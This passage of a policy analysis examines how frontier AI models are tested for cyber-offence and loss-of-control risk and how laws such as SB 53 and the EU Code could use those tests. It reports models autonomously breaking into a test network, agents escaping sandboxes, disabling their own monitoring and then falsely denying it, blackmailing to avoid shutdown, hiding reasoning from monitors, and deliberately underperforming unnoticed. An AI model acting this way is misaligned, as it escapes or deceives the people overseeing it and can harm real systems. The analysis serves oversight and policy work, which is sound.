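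GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Twelve runs is also a small sample, but 12 successes in 12 is a much more decisive result than 3 in 10. The true success rate under the same conditions is unlikely to be below about 74%.

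The runs cost little. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Headlines focused on its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

| Test | Model | Success | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, known flaws | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | GPT-6 Astra | 39.0% | |
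| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

### How far Zero Energy resembles a real company

Several conditions made the models' task easier than a real attack. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Automated protection was running on the network, but no security team was watching for intruders. The software lacked updates issued since September, and the institute had turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. Thesis9 compares this to starting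 with a foothold inside the company.

The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. That gives an attacker less to search but removes many of the usual ways in, such as an employee who opens a malicious attachment.

The models probably also did worse because they had no internet access and no human partner. The institute thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each improve the results, so it describes them as a lower bound on what the models can do.

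The absence of a security team seems the most important of these conditions, because defenders would have 15 hours to notice an intruder who needs that long. Irregular's results suggest that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while scores on evasion tasks rose only from 51% to 52%. If that pattern holds, a bank with staff monitoring its network around the clock is considerably safer than the range results suggest, but a small hospital with nobody watching at night benefits much less.

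There is also some evidence that these abilities carry over to real systems, since several developers' models reached outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most of them got in by basic means, such as using exposed credentials. Those systems were badly protected, so the incidents are weak evidence of how a model would do against a company with good security.

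### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest cyber threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI has since rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical.

Both conditions for a Critical rating depend on what counts as "hardened". UK AISI thinks its results support the rating, particularly under the condition about new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Both models carried out what AISI calls "original and experimental security research" to get into Zero Energy, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

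Irregular's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the rating. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

Both findings could be right, because the evaluators used different targets and may have put different amounts of effort into elicitation. They may also mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, and experts had reviewed its design. A sceptic could say that a network with old updates and a misconfigured connection is not hardened, but UK AISI could fairly answer that many real companies do no better. OpenAI was sensible to choose the higher rating when the evidence was mixed, because the main downside was extra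 safeguards and some delay. A law that used the word "hardened" to determine developers' duties would need to define it, or each developer could choose targets hard enough to keep its model below the threshold.

### What developers did after these results

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations, including makers of widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became common. This gave defenders a head start without requiring Anthropic to prove that its safeguards would hold if anyone could use the model. The head start was limited because GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well on UK AISI's tests. Anthropic's later split between Fable and Mythos keeps part of this approach.

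OpenAI released Astra with more safeguards after delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened them. The default version at launch could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests.

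Security professionals can apply for more access through OpenAI's Daybreak program, which gained a second tier in August. According to *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026), the higher tier gives partners a more advanced model. On 5 November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, for a small group of approved customers. Later that month, it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky requests and extra vetting for users seeking broader access.

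The Critical rating changed the terms of release but did not prevent it. The safety of that release depends on the safeguards, and the public has much less evidence about them than about the models' abilities. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the protection it provides is hard to estimate because it depends on what an attacker needs. Someone who needs one useful answer can keep trying. Someone who wants the model to run a whole intrusion must get many requests through, and OpenAI's separate monitoring may stop the account before they finish.

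Vetting can fail because attackers may get access through someone else's account. The NCSC has found attackers using "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to commercial models. Tests of the model can't measure how well the company checks its customers, so a regulator would have to examine those checks separately to know whether limiting access works.

### How the tests compare with the legal definitions

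Zero Energy fits SB 53's condition that a model carry out an attack without meaningful human oversight, because the models received a goal and did everything else. The exploit benchmarks fit it less well because they mostly show what a model could give to a human attacker, who would then choose the victim and direct the attack.

If a criminal gives a model a target and leaves it to run unattended, the attack seems to meet the condition that there be no meaningful oversight. If the criminal instead checks the model's progress every hour and corrects its mistakes, the attack may well be more dangerous, since UK AISI expects human steering to help, but it would fall less clearly within the Californian definition. A developer that wanted a short risk assessment could therefore concentrate on full autonomy and leave out the attacks that people are more likely to carry out. The EU Code of Practice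 avoids this problem by requiring signatories to assess cyber offence in general.

Taking control of one fictional company's research network also falls far short of SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The NotPetya malware did damage on this scale in 2017 by spreading through many companies at once. None of UK AISI's published results measures whether a model could make an attack spread, or how much damage the attack would then do.

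At $168 each, breaking into 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000 in model usage, which many criminal groups could afford. This assumes that every network is as weakly monitored as the range and that the attacker has a version of the model without safeguards. A court would also have to decide whether 1,000 break-ins by one operator are a single incident. The published tests therefore support a claim that autonomous attacks are feasible, but the developer could still dispute whether they could be catastrophic.

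Results with safeguards off show what could happen if someone stole the weights or found a reliable jailbreak. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release also needs results for the version that customers will get. UK AISI did not test that version on Zero Energy, and it has said that its results do not describe the models in public use.

More encouragingly, a demanding outside test can take only a few days if the range already exists. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. But UK AISI published the results two weeks after the release. It has also tested only OpenAI's models on this range so far, so nobody can yet compare them with the best models from Anthropic or Google.

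### The benefit to defenders

A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as attackers. Cyber risk differs in this way from biological weapons risk, where the most dangerous knowledge has few legitimate users. A strict rule could do harm by keeping a good model from the people who maintain hospital software or electricity networks.

OpenAI's security model is already helping defenders find software flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed as high severity. Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. The model also built working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders can use such exploits to decide which flaws to repair first,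 but attackers can use them to break in.

Software makers are also fixing flaws much faster. In November, the head of the NCSC said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. Many attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download. This complicates both sides of the disagreement, because tests on hardened networks reveal little about attacks that exploit a company's failure to install an old update,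 and strict limits on Astra would not have stopped someone using a free model. However, the attackers' choice of cheap models is what one would expect if the safeguards on the best models were working.

A fix also protects nobody until someone installs it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggle to keep up. A company has to check that an update won't break its own systems, while an attacker doesn't care whether a failed attempt breaks something. Counting the flaws a model finds will therefore overstate how much it helps defenders, particularly in organizations with few technical staff. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI announced six months of subsidized access and training for some of these organizations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts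 $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*.

Most statutes do not require developers to measure any of this. A company could comply with SB 53, for example, without mentioning defenders. The Forum's guide calls for companies to weigh the benefit to defenders when they manage cyber risk. The proposed FRONTIER Act would come closest to making this a legal question, since outside organizations would judge whether the largest developers' models do more good than harm. Those organizations would need better evidence than a count of flaws. A developer could report how many of the flaws its model found had a fix available within 30 days, and what share of affected users had installed it. If most users were still exposed months later, that would be a good reason to give defenders access before everyone else.

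### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would be to repeat the Zero Energy test on the public version of the same model, with its safeguards on. UK AISI's staff, or another group of skilled attackers, could spend several weeks trying to get the model to complete the attack, and then publish the time and cost. If the cost rose from $168 to $100,000, supporters of release with safeguards would have a strong case. If it rose only to $500, a regulator could reasonably apply the result with safeguards off to the released product.

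Adding a real security team to a range would address the other main objection. The team would work normal shifts without knowing when an attack would start, and testers would record how often the team stopped the model before it reached its goal. UK AISI already plans a version of Zero Energy with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This will test breaking in separately from moving around afterwards, but it will not show whether anyone would have noticed the attack.

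Measuring how much a model helps human attackers requires a trial with people. Researchers could recruit beginners and security professionals, give some of each access to a model, and have everyone attack the same practice network. This would be much easier to run than Active Site's laboratory study because it needs no physical materials and a computer can record every step. With about 40 people in each comparison group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 50%. UK AISI did not measure this kind of help on Zero Energy, although most developers' thresholds refer to it.

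Researchers could check the tests against real attacks. Governments already investigate serious incidents, and developers know which accounts they have blocked and what those users were trying to do. If investigators recorded which model an attacker used and how much of the work it did, researchers could compare those records with the model's earlier scores. Regulators would know that the tests' threshold for dangerous capability was too high if models that failed on the cyber ranges regularly turned up in successful attacks. If the strongest models rarely turned up even after a year or two on the market, regulators would have to find out whether safeguards had stopped attackers or attackers had not needed a stronger model.

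## Whether testing covers loss of control and models used only inside the company

A model can also do damage without an attacker directing it. SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assess loss of control. Some developers test for this and publish long reports on the results. Critics doubt that the tests would catch a capable model that was deceiving its developer.

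People also disagree about when legal duties should begin. Most testing and reporting duties take effect when a company releases a model to the public. By then, its staff may have used the model for months, often on systems that customers could not access.

### Tests for deception and sabotage

Researchers usually look for this behavior by giving a model a simulated job and a chance to misbehave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran frontier models as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations. Some models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. In simulations a year earlier, models had blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. Because the researchers were looking for failures, these cases show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

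A developer needs more than simulations to argue that a model is safe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It also thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. It bases this last claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to make models go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Finally, it argues that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

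These claims support one another, but several could fail together. If models had learned to hide their behavior, Anthropic's good experience with earlier models and its good test results could both be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also highlights a disclosure that Anthropic's training had put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to write for appearance, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

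In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

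They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

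If limited capabilities are the main reason for a low rating, the rating will not last long. Anthropic would need a new argument for each much more capable model, and that argument would have to rely on the safeguards and alignment tests that METR found unconvincing.

In its March review of an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use is not available before release, and it is never available for a model that stays inside the company. Internal use provides some experience, but outsiders usually learn only what the company tells them.

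In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September complained that, when training models, developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Fortune (2026). A legal pass mark for alignment would therefore be premature, but researchers need to see test results to develop better measures.

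### Tests of whether models can automate AI research

Developers also test whether a model could do AI research by itself. If models designed and trained their successors, capabilities might grow faster than people could check them. Several companies' safety frameworks therefore have a threshold for this ability.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had completed. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It acknowledged that it would need more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities through testing alone.

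For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. In November, METR (2026) described Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It had made that judgement on 23 September from an early snapshot, almost seven weeks before the model's release.

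Anthropic's best task-based tests also no longer separate the strongest models. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and that an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, scored 62.8%. The difference shows that Model 2 is better at this work, but neither score measures how close the company is to losing oversight of its own research.

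In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold gives little warning if the company and its evaluator cannot agree on whether a model has crossed it.

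METR carried out that review as part of a wider assessment, for which Anthropic gave it extensive non-public information. The assessment appeared on the same day as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on this question without being able to check it.

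### What the companies' agents have done

Developers' own incident reports provide evidence from real events rather than simulations. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government only learned of the breach in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

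The Hugging Face attack involved unreleased models. GovAI says they got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and then broke into the platform's live systems. The Medicare breach is harder to classify because an "OpenAI agent" could run on either a released or an unreleased model.

In October, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that the company thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. METR has found flaws in internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to GovAI and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

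Anthropic's four incidents also happened during testing, and one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company missed that case when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and found it in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Any duty to report incidents is limited in what it can achieve if a company can overlook a break-in by its own model for seven months.

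People disagree about whether such cases count as loss of control. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company later retreated from that letter. The mistake explains how Claude reached real systems, but not everything that models do in tests. In its own cyber tests, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, most by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that these included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

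None of these incidents came near SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm. They are better evidence of when problems can arise than of how severe they can be, since several happened before the public could use the model.

### Why a test before release can come too late

Companies have long used models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, and Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as more recent examples. A model that helps write a company's code could sabotage the company's safety research, weaken its security or influence the training of its next model. A test shortly before release might detect the problem only after the damage was done.

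Some models never reach the public. Anthropic's employees use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic covered Model 2 in its August report under its own policy, so the public knows that the model exists and roughly what it can do.

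Models used only inside the company may become more common. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in company tests. They also described models that hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees think the problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. There is also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

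The sources are anonymous and the companies have not published the tests, so it is hard to know how bad the problems are. But neither company's reply to Mills disputed the basic concern. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If companies used their best models only internally, a duty that began at release would never apply to the models that worry their employees most.

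Release is still a sensible starting point for other risks because, for example, a criminal cannot ask an internal model for help with a pathogen unless someone steals the model or gives the criminal access. Loss of control is different. Anthropic argues in its report that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use.

### What the laws require before release

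It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers internal use, and Pistillo examines arguments on both sides. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which can include supplying it for their own use, and to some companies abroad if people in the EU use the system's output. But it exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that using a model to train its successor is research. That argument would be harder to make if the same model also did the company's legal or personnel work.

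The Code of Practice fills part of the gap for models bound for the European market. Signatories must run lighter evaluations at points they set in advance during development, and must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act requires a framework covering the same subjects.

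As with the rest of the framework, the company decides how much to promise. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's risk report describes the company's review process before internal deployment, but if Calvin is right, California might have no way to penalize the company for skipping that review.

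Suppose the Massachusetts proposal has become law, and Heron's developer, which has signed the EU Code, finishes training a much more capable successor on 1 March 2028. Employees start using it on 15 March, and the public gets it on 15 September. The company published its last Massachusetts risk report and completed its last outside evaluation on 1 March.

| | AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Massachusetts text |
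|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: training ends | Lighter evaluations at points the company chose | Framework already applies | Registration and framework already apply | No new duty |
| 15 March: internal use begins | Lighter evaluations continue; unclear if the company never plans a release | Company must follow what its framework promises on internal use | Same as SB 53 | Next outside evaluation due by 29 June; next risk report due by 28 August |
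| 15 September: public release | Full risk assessment, Model Report and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Release report with summaries of tests | Release report with much the same content | No new duty; the regular schedule continues |

Under the Massachusetts text, employees could use the model for 106 days before the next outside evaluation was due, and for 166 days before the company had to cover it in a risk report. Those are long waits, but the deadlines would apply even if the company canceled the release. In that case, the duties in the bottom row for Europe, California and New York would never take effect. California's AB 1 would address the delay more directly by requiring an assessment before internal use began.

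### Developers' reasons against earlier duties

One objection is that internal use has no clear starting date. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" of models that it does not intend to release. Fully assessing each one would take a lot of work, mostly on models that nobody uses for anything important. Legislators can avoid this by limiting the duty to models in extensive use, as SB 53 does, or to those materially more capable than the company's released models, as Massachusetts would. They could also include any model with access to security systems or training code, regardless of its capability.

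A company has to run a model to test it. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, so a rule that only required tests before internal use would not have prevented the attack. It might even have given the company a reason to rush the tests. A better rule would require the developer to first show that its test environment was cut off from the internet, then test the model, and only then give it wider access.

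Developers also worry that outside evaluators working on site would see more of their secrets. GovAI suggests vetting and supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Anthropic seems to think the risk is manageable. According to a Japanese news report, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026), in October the company began giving six METR employees nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, and it has no veto over what they publish about risk.

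GovAI also considers the staff time required and the chance that evaluators will find something that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the staff time needed. The first assessment of this kind, at Anthropic in March, needed one METR employee for three weeks. That is a small burden for a frontier developer, although a continuous assessment would need more people. The parties can also agree in advance on how to publish findings and redact sensitive details. Such an agreement cannot remove all the legal risk, and probably should not, because finding serious misconduct is one reason to let evaluators in.

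Waiting until something goes wrong also has drawbacks. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Evaluators who already had access and knew the company's systems could have started sooner and seen more.

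### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

Developers could test the evaluators as well as the models. Suppose a company gives outside evaluators 20 models, ten of which it has secretly trained to sabotage certain kinds of code. If the evaluators found only four of the ten, their methods would be too unreliable to clear a real model. If they found all ten, the true detection rate for that kind of sabotage could still be as low as about 69%, so the company would need to repeat the exercise with more models and subtler faults. Even then, a model that had learned to deceive on its own might be harder to catch than one deliberately trained to deceive.

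Deciding when legal duties should start requires better records of when incidents happen. For every serious incident, developers could report whether the model was in training, testing or internal use, or already on the market. Duties that start at release would come too late if most serious incidents happened before then, but there would be less reason to add earlier duties if most happened afterwards, when millions of people use a model in ways that no tester thought of. Companies would have to search equally hard for incidents before and after release, since Anthropic found its January incident only because it went back through old transcripts.

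To show how far internal models are ahead of public ones, developers could also tell regulators each quarter how long employees had been using the strongest internal model and how much better it did than the best released model on the same tests. A lead of three weeks and a few points would make separate duties for internal use hard to justify. If the lead were closer to a year, a regulator who examined models only at release would have badly outdated information.

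## Whether test results are reliable enough to support a legal duty

Opponents of a testing duty argue that the tests are too immature to be the basis of a legal requirement. They say that if a law required developers to run the tests, or to pass them before release, officials and customers would treat a pass as proof of safety. In *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, Callahan argues that this has already happened. The US government cleared GPT-5.6 in June 2026 under its voluntary framework, although Callahan reports that three outside evaluators found evidence that the model reasoned about its tests and concealed its behavior during them.

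Supporters of a duty reply that imperfect tests still catch real dangers, and that developers will improve their tests once they have to defend them. GPT-6 Astra illustrates the first point. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tightened its internal controls once it determined that the model might reach the Critical cyber level. It encrypted copies of the model, paused work that did not meet the new rules, and made internal use depend on alignment tests.

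### Tests that stop too early

An AI agent works by reading and writing tokens (short pieces of text), and testers usually cap how many it can use to limit the cost. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual cap, and newer models generally scored higher at large budgets.

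In cybersecurity tests, a model's measured ability depends heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks were solved only when models had a budget of 10 million tokens or more. The institute also estimates the longest task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14. A developer that tested only up to the lower cap would therefore underestimate this measure by a factor of about seven.

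A larger computing budget does not always raise a model's test score. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token cap on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million barely changed its success rate. A law that fixed one budget for every test would therefore waste money on some tests and cut others short. A better law would require testers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what a realistic attacker would pay. AISI is trying to work out these minimum budgets for its own tests.

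### Models that recognize a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

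There is some evidence that models notice tests unprompted, which does not follow from their ability to spot one when asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites findings of internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% in real conversations with Claude.

How this knowledge affects models' behavior is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of openly available models, finds only a weak link between recognizing a test and behaving differently in it. For *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. With less awareness, the model Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks about twice as often (42% against 20%), while another, QwQ, did so somewhat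 less often (29% against 36%). A regulator therefore cannot correct for test recognition by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

Evaluators have already had to qualify their conclusions. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for deception, could not rule out that the model's awareness of the tests partly explained its low rates of deception. Anthropic said it still considered the model safe, but called the finding an "urgent sign" that it needed more realistic tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. That was honest, and a law should allow it. A statute that demanded a verdict by the release date would put evaluators under pressure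 to give one they did not believe.

A model's ability to recognize tests is less of a problem for tests of what it can do than for tests of how it chooses to behave. A model that recognizes a hacking test, for example, still has to fail on purpose to get a low score. However, OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to fail on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which Astra was given such instructions, so it does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

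### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models score so highly that it can no longer rank them. UK AISI's set of narrow hacking tests includes tasks that would take a person up to 12 hours. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, so the set cannot measure how much further the models' abilities extend. In biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that one set of long-form questions about biological threats is saturated, while the Virology Capabilities Test still left room for higher scores in July, when the best models scored around 52%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached about 61%.

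A saturated benchmark can still indicate danger, since a perfect score on questions about weapons is a reason for concern. But such a benchmark is much less useful for comparing models, and the EU Code's exception for models "similarly safe" to earlier ones depends on comparison.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example of a test format that failed to show a difference between two models. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the virology test, in which each question had a single correct choice. The test's makers later recommended a harder format, in which a model must find every correct choice. On that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A company relying on the easier format could have said in good faith that its new model was no better at virology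 than the old one.

### Scores that depend on the test conditions

Question format affects results on other kinds of safety test too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, March 2026, revised October) reports 60,112 scored tests on six models, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). A smaller experiment in the study compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions, and scores on the safety tests differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others.

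The main experiment tested scaffolds, the software that developers build around a model to make it work as an agent. Two of the three scaffolds hardly changed the average score. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. This scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. With it, the share of answers that resisted sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 but rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

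Gringras also estimated how reliable a single combined safety score would be, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfectly consistent). The estimate was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is far too uncertain for a release decision. Counting refusals by searching for keywords, as an earlier version of the study did, would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

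None of these tests measured help with weapons or hacking, so their results do not apply directly to the risks the laws cover. But the comparison of o1 and o3 suggests that dangerous-capability tests have a similar weakness. Developers also make ordinary mistakes, as when OpenAI misconfigured a medical benchmark and had to correct Astra's published scores 19 days after release. If a law set a pass mark of 80%, an error or a change of format could decide whether a model passed.

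### What a clean result proves

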